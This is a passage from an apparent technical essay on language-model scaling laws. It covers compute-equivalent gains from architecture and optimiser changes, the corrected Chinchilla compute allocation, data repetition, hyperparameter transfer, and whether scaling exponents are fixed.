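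Part of the reversal is due to a scarcity of filtered text. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the text, or about 14 million tokens, so large models had to be trained on the same text many times. A developer who still has fresh filtered text may be far from the crossing. From experiments with larger pools, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on a 240-trillion-token web collection could work better without filtering from about 10^30 FLOP.

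The compute gain from a better design can also shrink as models grow, without disappearing. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) discusses experiments in which newer optimisers were worth about 1.4 times the compute at 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. Tuning is one possible reason, as it was in the optimiser comparisons by Qiu and colleagues.

f can also fall and then rise as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues derived the gain from replacing the 2020 rule for dividing compute between parameters and data with the 2022 rule. Their formula gives a gain of about 2.6 at 10^16 FLOP, 1.1 at 10^18 and 3.4 at 10^22. The two rules recommend similar models from about 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP and increasingly different ones below and above that, so a power law fitted to only part of the range from 10^16 to 10^22 would predict the rest badly.

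### A loss the old design cannot reach

If the new design gets below the old one's floor, no amount of compute lets the old design match it, so C′ does not exist and the gain measured from the new design's budget is infinite. The gain measured from the old design's budget, f(C), is finite everywhere but eventually grows in proportion to C, because a fixed amount of compute is enough for the new design to match the old one at any budget.

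Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, limited every recipe to the same 200 million tokens. The standard recipe of repeating the data and enlarging the model soon failed. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million because it had overfitted, or learned details of the training text that do not carry over to new text. With much stronger weight decay, which keeps parameters small during training, the loss fell steadily with model size towards a fitted floor of 3.43. But averaging the outputs of only three separately trained 300-million-parameter models brought the loss below that floor.

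The floor of 3.43 is extrapolated from four model sizes, and such estimates varied by up to 0.02 between repeated runs. The averaged models have a fitted floor of 3.34, or 3.27 with better settings, so the difference between the recipes is larger than that variation. The gain is infinite only while the data are fixed, because more text would lower the floor of the single-model recipe too. Kim and colleagues therefore measure the gain in data, which gives a finite figure. They estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match their best recipe, which combines larger models with averaging.

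### What a count of operations leaves out

FLOP measure only arithmetic, but developers also pay for time, energy and failed runs. Gundlach and colleagues note that FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out a transformer's comparisons between tokens, shortens training without changing the number of operations. Measured in FLOP, its gain is therefore a factor of 1, or no improvement. If a method halves the running time, the same chips can perform twice as many operations in the same number of days, so the developer can move further along the existing scaling curve. Measured in chip-hours, the method would count as a twofold design gain.

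Published figures sometimes mix the two units. Sanderson and colleagues credit DeepSeek-V3 with a gain of about 11 over Llama 3.1 405B, but this figure compares hours on two different kinds of chip. They acknowledge the problem and prefer other estimates. Chen and colleagues avoid it by reporting their gains in both FLOP and running time. The gains rise with scale in both units.

A design's measured compute depends on which operations are counted. NESTOR uses no more compute than its rivals by Chu and colleagues' full count, but 4% to 8% more by the common approximation that leaves out comparisons between tokens. That difference would remove a large part of a gain of 1.13.

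Training stability is harder to express as a ratio. Some changes to how a network rescales its internal values reduce FLOP only modestly but make training much more reliable. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with SGD, a simple optimiser, at batch sizes above 128. A curve fitted only to successful runs leaves out the compute used by failed ones. A developer planning a run that lasts months may also value a lower risk of failure more than a small reduction in operations.

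### Moderate and substantial gains

From here on, a gain is moderate if it is worth less than a tenfold increase in compute at the scale in question, and substantial if it is worth more. Any such boundary is a convention, but this one fits Amodei's account, in which AI companies frequently find multipliers of about 1.2, occasionally about 2 and rarely about 10. At the 4.1-fold annual growth in training budgets that Gundlach and colleagues cite, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months.

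The convention concerns the size of a gain at a given budget, whereas the distinction between constants and exponents concerns how the gain changes with the budget. A better constant could be worth 20 times the compute at every scale. A better exponent can be worth very little for a long time, because the growth of f depends on the ratio of the exponents:

| Improvement in the exponent | Increase in compute needed for f to grow tenfold |
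|---|---|
| 2% | 10^51 times |
| 5% | 10^21 times |
| 10% | 10^11 times |
| 25% | 100,000 times |
| 50% | 1,000 times |

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM belongs near the bottom of this table. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 7.9 at one loss and 29 at a lower loss, so the advantage grew from moderate to substantial within their small experiments.

Chen and colleagues' best variant, which adds layers partway through training, belongs near the 5% row. On one dataset, its gain over a standard transformer was 1.6 at 10^20 FLOP, and they project a gain of 2.7 at 10^25 FLOP, which they call the budget of a modern pretraining run. At that rate, the gain would reach 10 at around 10^37 FLOP, about a trillion times that budget. A developer who never trains beyond 10^25 FLOP would save more compute from a design with a constant gain of 3.

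## Adding compute to one part of a design and re-optimising the rest

A growth rule changes every part of a design as the budget grows. A developer can instead put all the extra compute into one part, most simply by training a larger model on the same text. The text then becomes a bottleneck, meaning a fixed part that limits how much compute added elsewhere can help. In the formula L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, increasing N while D stays the same shrinks the size penalty A/N^a towards zero but leaves the data penalty B/D^b unchanged, so the loss approaches E + B/D^b instead of E.

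### More parameters on the same text

Gopher and Chinchilla, which used about the same compute, make a convenient comparison. *Chinchilla Scaling* provides the constants. It refitted the formula to 240 training runs read off a chart in the 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, and obtained

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The table applies this formula to the two real models and to three imaginary versions of Gopher.

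| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (6ND), relative to Gopher | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.2 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Gopher with ten times the parameters | 2.8 trillion | 300 billion | 10 | 0.023 | 0.132 | 1.97 |
| Gopher with infinitely many parameters | unlimited | 300 billion | unlimited | 0 | 0.132 | 1.95 |
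| Gopher with ten times the text | 280 billion | 3 trillion | 10 | 0.050 | 0.057 | 1.92 |

Enlarging Gopher tenfold would have lowered its loss to about Chinchilla's level. Enlarging it without limit would have lowered the loss to 1.95, which a run that divides its compute optimally reaches with about three times Gopher's compute. So by the convention used here, even infinite compute used to enlarge Gopher gives only a moderate gain.

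Scaling up one part alone is sometimes efficient. Training Gopher on ten times as much text lowers its loss to 1.92, almost exactly what the best division of ten times the compute would achieve. This works because Gopher was too large for its original data.

Developers at the time were mostly adding to the wrong part. Hoffmann and colleagues list five large models from 2020 to 2022 with 137 billion to 530 billion parameters, and four of the five used close to 300 billion tokens. The largest, Megatron-Turing NLG, had 530 billion parameters and 270 billion tokens. It took about 70% more compute than Gopher, and the refitted formula puts its loss only 0.005 lower. (The formula describes DeepMind's text, so for other developers' models this is a rough guide.)

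Whether an infinitely large Gopher would have a lower loss than Chinchilla depends on how the constants are rounded. With the values printed in the 2022 paper, its loss is 1.941 and Chinchilla's is 1.937, which would mean that no number of parameters could have made up for training Gopher on less text. The paper printed the data exponent as 0.28, but comments in its source files give 0.2849. *Chinchilla Scaling* calculates that this rounding inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. With the unrounded values, the infinitely large Gopher has a slightly lower loss than Chinchilla, at 1.914 against 1.921.

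The unrounded values are also faulty. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over their runs instead of summing them, which made the result so small that the fitting program stopped early. The resulting constants imply about 70 training tokens per parameter. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20, which its two other estimation methods supported, and the refit also gives about 20. Epoch AI notes on its *Chinchilla Scaling* page that several works had relied on the faulty constants before the refit, including *chinchilla's wild implications*, a popular blog post about running out of training text.

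The formula's shape may also be wrong. It adds the two penalties, so it assumes that a shortage of text harms a huge model exactly as much as a small one. *Skaling* (2026) tested a law in which the two penalties interact. On one large collection of training runs, the new law cut the error in extrapolating to larger models by about two thirds, and the error in extrapolating to more text by about half. When model size and amount of text were extrapolated together, its advantage was small unless the fit used only a narrow set of runs. The figure of 1.95 comes from extrapolating to an infinitely large model, the most extreme case possible, so it is only a rough estimate of the limit.

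### Two rules for dividing compute

Developers had a reason to favour larger models, because Kaplan and colleagues had concluded in 2020 that the best number of parameters grows with compute, C, as C^0.73 and the best number of training tokens as C^0.27. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues put both exponents at about 0.5. With ten times the compute, the 2020 rule gives a model about 5.5 times larger and a training text 1.8 times longer, while the 2022 rule multiplies each by about 3.2.

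Under the loss formula, the best N grows as C^(b/(a + b)), so the 2022 rule follows if the exponents a and b are nearly equal. The refitted exponents give C^0.51.

An error in this rule matters more as the budget grows. Under the 2020 rule the data penalty shrinks as C^(−0.27 × 0.366), or about C^(−0.10), whereas under the best rule the whole reducible loss shrinks as C^(−0.18). The size penalty soon becomes negligible, and the data penalty, which shrinks more slowly, then determines the slope. Two developers with the same architecture, optimiser and text could therefore measure quite different scaling exponents only because one of them divides the compute badly.

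Porian and colleagues found out where the 2020 rule came from by reproducing it and then correcting the method one step at a time. They used more than 900 training runs on two collections of web text. The 2020 paper's exponent for model size was 0.88 before an adjustment for batch size.

| Method | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 method | 0.86 | 0.84 |
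| Also count the final layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also match learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Every important error affected small models most. Leaving out the final layer made them look smaller than they were, so the best model size seemed to rise too fast with compute. The long warmup made them process extra text, which inflated the best amount of text at low budgets. That amount then hardly needed to grow as budgets rose, so nearly all the additional compute seemed best used for making the model larger. A fixed batch of 524,288 tokens also left the smallest models with only a few hundred training steps.

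Hoffmann and colleagues had instead blamed the 2020 runs for not lowering the learning rate on a schedule matched to their length. When Porian and colleagues tested this, matching the schedule moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and they still got 0.50 with a well-tuned constant learning rate. Learning-rate decay reduces the loss, especially at larger budgets, but has little effect on the best split.

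Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar diagnosis mostly by calculation. The 2020 paper left the embedding parameters, the table that turns tokens into internal numbers, out of its parameter count. If a network keeps its proportions, this table grows with the width and the remaining parameters grow with the cube of the width, so the table's share of the total is large in small networks and shrinks towards zero as they grow. In models like DeepMind's, the table accounts for half of all parameters when the rest number about 10 million. Pearce and Song assumed the 2022 formula was correct, used it to generate artificial training curves for 20 models with 790 to 1.58 billion non-embedding parameters, and analysed the curves with the 2020 method. This gave an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on the constants. They then trained five tiny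 real models, which gave 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

Counting alone therefore raises the exponent from 0.5 to about 0.73, the figure Kaplan and colleagues reported after their adjustment. Reaching the 0.88 they had measured directly also requires the warmup. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the analysis behind the 2022 rule in various ways and confirmed the rule's guidance.

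### What the better split was worth

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that moving from the 2020 rule to the 2022 rule was equivalent to having 3.7 times the compute at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. They assumed the 2022 formula is correct, used it to calculate the loss of a model following the 2020 rule, and then calculated how much less compute the 2022 rule needs to match it. At large budgets the gain grows roughly as the square root of compute. However, they used the rounded constants, and with the refitted ones the gain falls from 3.7 to between 2.3 and 2.4.

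It also assumes that developers followed the 2020 rule, and Gundlach and colleagues say that for many models nobody knows whether they did. The published sizes suggest that developers followed it only loosely. At Gopher's budget the rule, as Gundlach and colleagues write it, prescribes about 720 billion parameters and less than 120 billion tokens. According to the refitted formula, such a model would use about six times as much compute as necessary. Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, used about twice as much as necessary. The same calculation gives a factor of about 1.6 for GPT-3 (175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens) and nearly 3 for Megatron-Turing NLG.

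So the mistake probably did less harm than you would estimate from the literal rule, and correcting it brought a moderate gain for all three of these models. The gain was heading towards a substantial one, because the amount of text stayed near 300 billion tokens and each larger model was further from the right balance between model size and text.

Unlike most design improvements, re-optimising the split needed no new text, architecture or chips. DeepMind already had these and lacked only an accurate measurement. The smaller model also took less compute to run, a saving not counted in training compute.

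### Settings that must change with size

The split between parameters and text is one of several settings that depend on model size. A developer who enlarges a model but keeps the old learning rate, starting weights or weight decay has held part of the design fixed, as DeepMind did with the amount of text it used to train Gopher.

The maximal update parametrisation, or muP, adjusts the starting weights and learning rates as width changes. Qiu and colleagues reduce it to one requirement: a training step should change the output of every layer by an amount that does not depend on width. With the standard optimiser Adam, doubling the width means dividing the inner layers' starting weights by √2 and halving their learning rate. The two factors differ because random starting weights partly cancel when a unit adds up its inputs, while the effects of a training step all have the same sign. The final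 layer's starting weights also need halving. Other optimisers produce updates of different sizes and need different rules. For the inner layers of a network trained with Muon, a newer optimiser, the best learning rate does not depend on width as long as the layers keep their proportions.

Qiu and colleagues tested how well learning rates transfer across transformers from 128 to 4,096 units wide. For every optimiser they tried, reusing the narrow network's rate gave lower losses under muP than under the conventional rule, which uses one rate for all widths. Depth also needs a correction, and dividing each layer's contribution by the number of layers let them reuse settings from a 3-layer network at 192 layers.

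The transfer is imperfect because muP was derived for infinitely wide networks trained for a fixed number of steps. In real, finite networks, the best learning rate for some of the newer optimisers kept drifting upwards with width. Applying the optimiser to fixed-size blocks of weights removed most of the drift, as did forcing each update to have exactly the intended strength. Compute-optimal training also breaks the fixed-step assumption, since larger models train for longer. Qiu and colleagues found that learning rates tuned at a width of 256 still worked well at 2,048 under compute-optimal training. They are cautious about extrapolating much further, because a larger study of Adam by other researchers found that muP can set the rate considerably too high.

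The theory wrongly recommends the same weight decay at every width. In the experiments, the best decay was inversely proportional to width for all three optimisers tested. Scaling the decay correctly matters as much as scaling the learning rate correctly. With both scaled correctly, Muon had a steady advantage, equivalent to giving the standard optimiser about 1.4 times the compute. When Qiu and colleagues instead scaled Muon's learning rate and decay in the way that suits the standard optimiser, the advantage at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1 times.

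If a setting gets further from its best value as models grow, the gap between each model's loss and the loss it could have reached widens slightly, and the fitted line is flatter than it should be. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues fit a separate recipe to each architecture they compare.

Bad settings can also have the opposite effect, making the loss seem to fall faster with compute than it would in a well-tuned design. Porian and colleagues found that shortening the warmup and tuning the optimiser each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at the smallest budgets, where the 2020 settings did the most harm. Anyone extrapolating from the uncorrected results would have expected too much from a larger model.

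Finding the right settings takes little compute compared with a large training run. Porian and colleagues used about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 0.03% of Chinchilla's training compute, to find how the best batch size and learning rate change with model size. In hindsight, they judge that models of up to 57 million parameters would have been enough, which would have taken less than a tenth of the compute they used. But researchers may have to repeat the search whenever they change another part of the design. Qiu and colleagues found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters was 9.6 with Adam and 7.4 with Muon, probably because models learn faster with Muon and so gain less from additional text.

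### When there is no more text

DeepMind could fix Gopher's imbalance because it had more text, but developers will not always have more. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year while the text on the web grows by 3%. A developer who has used all the available text can train on it again. Each complete pass through the data is called an epoch.

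Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to measure what repeated text is worth. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters that went through 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion different tokens. Their formula replaces the number of tokens processed with an effective number, D′:

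D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. R* is a fitted constant of about 15. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) explains that the formula approximates a geometric series in which each pass is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. For an R* of 15, that fraction is about 6%.

| Passes through the text | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
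|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 times the unique text |
| 4 | 3.7 times |
| 16 | 10.5 times |
| 64 | 15.8 times |
| unlimited | 16 times |

Repeating a fixed collection of text is therefore at most as useful as training once on 16 times as much unique text. Up to about four passes, repeated text is nearly as useful as new text, but well beyond 16 passes, further repeats add almost nothing. In the formula, parameters beyond the number that suits the unique text also have diminishing returns, and these diminish faster. A developer short of text should therefore use more of any extra compute for additional passes than for a larger model. Muennighoff and colleagues confirmed this with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP. A model 27% smaller than the 2022 rule recommends reached a lower loss than one of the recommended size.

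This result implies that having only 300 billion tokens limited Gopher less than it appears from the first table, and that most of Gopher's shortfall came from how DeepMind divided the compute between model size and training tokens. A model of Chinchilla's size could have gone through Gopher's text between four and five times and reached a loss of about 1.98, close to Chinchilla's 1.97. This estimate is approximate because it combines formulas fitted to two different collections of text, but repeating text a few times makes it only slightly less useful in any case.

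Other kinds of text can also make up for a shortage of natural-language data. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing Python code into the training data could double the effective number of tokens, even when they tested the models only on natural language.

The formula leaves out the possibility that more compute does harm. Some of the models in the study got worse partway through training, including ones trained for 44 epochs, because they had overfitted. Muennighoff and colleagues expected that suitable regularisation, meaning methods that discourage a model from memorising its training text, could prevent this. Kim and colleagues later showed that it can. Under their limit of 200 million tokens, the standard recipe improved by less than 0.1 when they made the model ten times larger. Then they retuned three settings for each size:

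| Parameters | Weight decay | Epochs | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 | 0.003 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 | 0.003 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 | 0.001 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 | 0.001 |

The usual weight decay is 0.1, so the largest models needed about 30 times as much. Adding parameters had been useless before the rest of the design was re-optimised. Afterwards, the part of the loss above the floor of 3.43 shrank almost in proportion to 1/N, so the exponent was close to 1, compared with 0.34 in Hoffmann and colleagues' fit.

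The training text was still limited, though. Under the fitted law, a model with 1.4 billion parameters is already within about 0.04 of the floor, so adding more parameters gains little despite the steep exponent. Kim and colleagues got below the floor by averaging separately trained models. One explanation they discuss is that a single model tends to learn only one of several patterns that would each predict the text, and separately trained models learn different ones.

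The averaged models then needed retuning. Training for more epochs with less weight decay made each model worse on its own but lowered the loss floor for a large group from 3.34 to 3.27. A developer who tuned each model for its own performance would have missed this improvement.

Averaging several models multiplies the compute needed to run the system, but a single model can be trained to keep most of the benefit. Kim and colleagues trained one 300-million-parameter model to imitate a group of eight. It kept 83% of the group's advantage, and its loss was below the single-model floor of 3.43. The methods also helped in a more practical setting, when they continued training an existing model on mathematical text. Averaged models trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens beat the default recipe trained on 73 billion. Chen and colleagues report a comparable effect from running the text through the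 same layers repeatedly, which adds computation without adding parameters that could memorise the text.

### Does clean scaling require every bottleneck to be gone?

One account of cases like these holds that loss falls smoothly and reliably with added compute only once a design meets several conditions. The training objective has to keep rewarding better prediction, and the text has to contain enough learnable structure. The network has to be able to represent that structure and pass training signals through all its layers. The optimiser has to stay stable, the settings have to suit the model's size, and the software has to work on thousands of chips at once. Clean power laws appear only when none of these limits the result. On this view, a bottleneck is usually a small inefficiency that grows with scale until it cancels the gain from extra compute, rather than a hard limit.

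This account explains why researchers took so long to discover scaling, even though making a network bigger is easy to try. It also gives design research a different purpose. An architectural change that hardly affects a small model may matter a great deal if it removes something that would have limited a large one.

Kim and colleagues' experiment fits this pattern closely. With ordinary weight decay, performance eventually got worse as models grew, and it followed a smooth power law only after retuning. The optimiser comparisons also fit, since a gain that seemed to fade with scale was steady once the learning rate and weight decay were set by suitable rules.

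A clean power law does not prove that a design is free of bottlenecks, because an error that changes gradually with model size can shift the slope without bending the line. This happened with the 2020 allocation rule. When Porian and colleagues reproduced the original method, with its miscounted layer, overlong warmup and untuned optimiser, their points fell almost perfectly on a straight line, but its slope was wrong. The fit explained 99.8% of the variation on one dataset and 99.9% on the other, where it was slightly better than the fully corrected fit.

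Extrapolation is a harder test. Porian and colleagues fitted a power law with a floor to the best loss at each compute budget. It predicted larger runs well when they had tuned the optimiser for each model size, and poorly in their other experiments. They then trained a model with 901 million parameters at 8 × 10^19 FLOP, beyond the range of the fit, and its loss of 2.94 matched the predicted trend. They suggest that a predictable loss curve is a sign of well-chosen settings. This supports a weaker version of the account, in which removing the bottlenecks makes a scaling law trustworthy beyond the measured range.

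Loss can also scale smoothly despite a bottleneck. In Kim and colleagues' retuned experiment, the training text was limited to 200 million tokens, but the loss still followed a smooth curve in the number of parameters. The shortage of text raised the floor of that curve. The loss formula has the same property, because with D fixed it remains an exact power law in N that levels off at E + B/D^b.

A bottleneck can thus raise the floor of a scaling curve, flatten its slope or make the trend break down, and only the last is obvious on a chart. The raised floor is the hardest to recognise because it looks just like the irreducible loss of the data. With 200 million tokens, three small models averaged together achieved a loss below 3.43, the floor of Kim and colleagues' curve for single models. Someone who saw only that curve could reasonably have taken 3.43 for the lowest loss achievable with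 that much data.

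## Design improvements worth a constant factor

Many of the routine improvements to transformers since 2017 seem to be worth about the same multiple of compute at every scale, and most of them are small.

### What single components are worth

Gundlach and colleagues measured these improvements with ablations, experiments that remove or revert one component to see what it contributed. They began with a 3.6-million-parameter transformer built from modern components. For each ablation, they retuned the learning rate and trained the model on 20 tokens per parameter. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that all of them reached.

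| Older component | Newer component | Gain in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling internal values after each layer's main operation | Rescaling them before it | 1.87 times |
| SGD | AdamW | 1.67 times |
| Sinusoidal encoding of token positions | Rotary encoding | 1.44 times |
| GELU, a non-linear function inside each layer | SwiGLU | 1.17 times |
| Layer normalisation, a rescaling formula | RMSNorm, a simpler formula | 1.09 times |
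| Earlier learning-rate schedules | Cosine schedule | under 1.05 times |

None of the changes doubled efficiency, and half of them improved it by less than 20%. The models tested were also very weak. At a loss of 5.3, a model typically assigns the correct token a probability of 0.5%. Gundlach and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, because these are hard to train at such small sizes. From published comparisons, they estimate that gain at a factor of about 2 at most.

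### Why the gains overlap

Multiplying these gains overstates their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues also built an old-style transformer by reverting the normalisation, position encoding, activation function and schedule all at once. The separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the old-style one. The discrepancy carries over to the comparison with an LSTM, where the product is 21.7 but the measured gain is 7.9.

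They explain this by analogy with a Model T engine, which might perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the rest of the car is incompatible with it. An ablation similarly puts an old component into a network designed around newer ones, so the measured loss of efficiency includes the effect of the mismatch. Suppose two components double efficiency together but do nothing separately. Removing either one loses the whole doubling, so each ablation would show a factor of 2, and multiplying the two factors would give 4 instead of 2.

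If this is right, adding components to an old design should produce less double counting than removing them from a new one. Sanderson and colleagues added layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention to scaled-down versions of GPT-2. At about 50 million parameters, the separate gains multiply to 3.65, and the measured gain from the combination was 3.48. At about 110 million, the figures are 1.92 and 1.80. These results support the explanation only indirectly, because the components and model sizes differ from those in the ablations.

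The size of the overlap also depends on how the gain is calculated. The 1.33 figure comes from curves fitted across many model sizes. When Gundlach and colleagues used individual training runs instead, the old-style transformer was 2.7 times less efficient than the modern one, much closer to the predicted 3.55. They had no fitted curves for the single ablations, so 2.7 is probably the fairer figure to compare with 3.55. Using individual runs also lowers the gain over the LSTM from 7.9 to 5.9. By either method, all the tested changes together improve efficiency by less than a factor of ten at this scale.

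The fitted curves have nearly the same slope, with a scaling exponent of 0.089 for the old-style transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. If the difference is real, the gain grows by about 10% for every tenfold increase in compute, so a gain of 1.33 at 10^15 FLOP would reach only about 2.7 at 10^22. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that none of the four changes is likely to affect the exponent much by itself, although opposite effects could have cancelled out. They also found little difference in slope between SGD and AdamW.

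Sanderson and colleagues' results look less constant. They classify layer normalisation and rotary encoding as useful at every scale, yet the combined gain fell from 3.48 to 1.80 when the model roughly doubled in size. Some of this fall is noise. FlashAttention only reorders the same arithmetic, so it should score about 1, but it scored 1.06 in the smaller model. A single comparison can therefore be wrong by several percent, which is too little to explain a fall of almost half. The team trained both models for the same 50,000 steps, far short of convergence, so the fall may reflect how little training the larger model received.

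### Optimisers as a test case

Comparing optimisers is a better test of whether a gain stays constant, because researchers can swap them while keeping the architecture and training text the same. AdamW scales the update to each parameter separately, while newer optimisers such as Muon and SOAP treat each weight matrix as a whole. Muon adjusts the proposed update so that it changes the weights about equally strongly in every direction.

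Estimates of Muon's advantage over AdamW vary. According to Qiu and colleagues, Jingyuan Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that Muon was consistently twice as efficient on models with 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon needed 10% to 15% fewer tokens on models with 100 million to 4 billion parameters, which makes it only 1.1 to 1.2 times as efficient.

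Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, argue that many of the larger claimed speedups came from badly tuned baselines. Several earlier comparisons had trained AdamW with settings from the GPT-3 recipe. Tuning only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model, which could account for a claimed twofold gain.

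They then tuned eleven optimisers separately, changing one setting at a time until no further change helped. To calculate each speedup, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at each model size and read off how many tokens AdamW would need to match the other optimiser. No optimiser was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The speedup from Muon and SOAP fell from 1.4 times at 130 million parameters to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion, where Muon no longer improved average benchmark scores. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter.

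In the same experiments, the advantage of these optimisers grew with the amount of training text. SOAP overtook Muon when the models trained on at least eight times the usual 20 tokens per parameter. A developer who trains a small model on a lot of text might therefore gain more from them than the trend with model size suggests.

Qiu and colleagues dispute that the advantage shrinks. They found that it stayed at about 1.4 times when they scaled the learning rate and weight decay correctly, and halving and doubling both settings for the larger models did not improve the results. For their largest models, Wen and colleagues had extrapolated only the settings that had seemed to change with size in smaller tests. These included weight decay for AdamW, but only the learning rate for Muon. Muon's weight decay therefore stayed a fixed multiple of its learning rate, a convention that Qiu and colleagues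 found can suit Muon badly. This may account for part of the decline.

A small tuning error can noticeably change the estimated gain. If total loss falls with compute at an exponent of 0.05, a gain of 1.4 lowers the loss by only about 1.2% more than a gain of 1.1. Wen and colleagues ran a full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, and their extrapolated settings came within 0.003 of the best loss. They describe no such check for Muon at that size.

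Results from larger models also make it less likely that the advantage disappears. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained multi-billion-parameter models at NVIDIA on trillions of tokens, and both newer optimisers consistently beat AdamW. At batch sizes of up to 100 million tokens, AdamW's results got worse while theirs held up. This suggests that the gain depends on batch size, so an advantage that is constant at one batch size might grow if developers use larger batches for larger runs. These results don't directly contradict the prediction for 7 billion parameters, which was for training on much less text.

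Fitting a separate scaling law to each optimiser does not settle whether their exponents differ. In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) fitted separate laws to five optimisers, using models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The fits imply a compute exponent of about 0.21 for AdamW and 0.16 for Muon, but also a lower loss floor for Muon (1.90, against 2.11 for AdamW). When they left out one run at a time, the fitted constants changed a great deal, although the predicted losses hardly changed. For AdamW, the coefficient on model size was 4,966 with an error of 4,612.

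Volkova and colleagues therefore gave all the optimisers the same exponents and floor. Each optimiser then has only two numbers of its own, one that multiplies the effective number of parameters and one that multiplies the effective number of tokens. This law extrapolates better, but it assumes equal exponents and so can't show that they are equal. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) offers more direct evidence. The exponents it extracts from Qiu and colleagues' data range only from 0.049 to 0.051 across optimisers. Even that difference would change the gain by less than 20% over a range of about 50-fold in compute, so the data are consistent with a constant advantage or a slowly growing one.

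### The argument that exponents are fixed

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that near-equal exponents are what we should expect, because general features of language models fix them. Their argument has four premises:

1. The loss due to unfinished training falls as training time to the power −1/3. Training time here means the sum of the learning rates over all steps. The network's last operation, called softmax, turns its outputs into probabilities. When one next token is far more likely than the others, softmax becomes strongly non-linear and the training signal weakens as a power law.
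2. The loss due to limited width is proportional to 1/width. A network represents many more features of text than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other. A wider network has less interference.
3. The loss due to limited depth is proportional to 1/depth. Most layers make similar small corrections, and their errors partly average out.
4. These three losses add up, together with an irreducible floor. Changes to the text or the architecture alter the coefficient on each loss but leave the mechanisms, and so the exponents, in place.

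The usual scaling law follows from these premises. If every step uses new text, training time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens D, so the data penalty falls as D^(−1/3). A transformer has about 12 × width² × depth parameters. If width and depth grow in proportion, each grows as the cube root of the parameter count N, and the size penalty falls as N^(−1/3). The best split of compute C then grows both N and D as C^(1/2), so reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6). Liu and Gore conclude that researchers who want better models soon should study the coefficients.

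Even if the exponent were fixed, design improvements could still bring substantial gains. At an exponent of 1/6, halving the coefficients on both penalties has the same effect as multiplying compute by 64.

The predicted exponent of 0.167 is close to the 0.154 from Hoffmann and colleagues' constants and the 0.178 from the refit. Liu and Gore also tested the time law on Pythia, a family of eight public models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. When they let the exponent vary for four of the models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) extends the result to seven optimisers. The optimisers' loss curves during training differed in shape, but for all seven the tuned loss fell with the amount of data at close to the −1/3 power.

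Older experiments, such as those of Hestness and colleagues in 2017, support the claim that design affects only the coefficients. Gundlach and colleagues report that Bansal and colleagues (2022) also found little change in the exponent for machine translation. But these results fit equally well with the theory of Bahri and colleagues, in which the exponent comes from the structure of the data. The theories predict different results when the text changes, so comparing architectures on the same text can't show which is right.

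The exponents of 0.09 to 0.11 from Porian and colleagues and Gundlach and colleagues are harder to reconcile with 0.167. Liu and Gore would answer that such small models are still at an early stage, in which predictions are spread over many tokens and the exponent depends on the data. They cite a theory based on language statistics that predicts a data exponent of 0.14 to 0.19 at this stage. If the exponent for model size were the same, the compute exponent would be half that, or 0.07 to 0.095, which roughly matches the smaller models' exponents.

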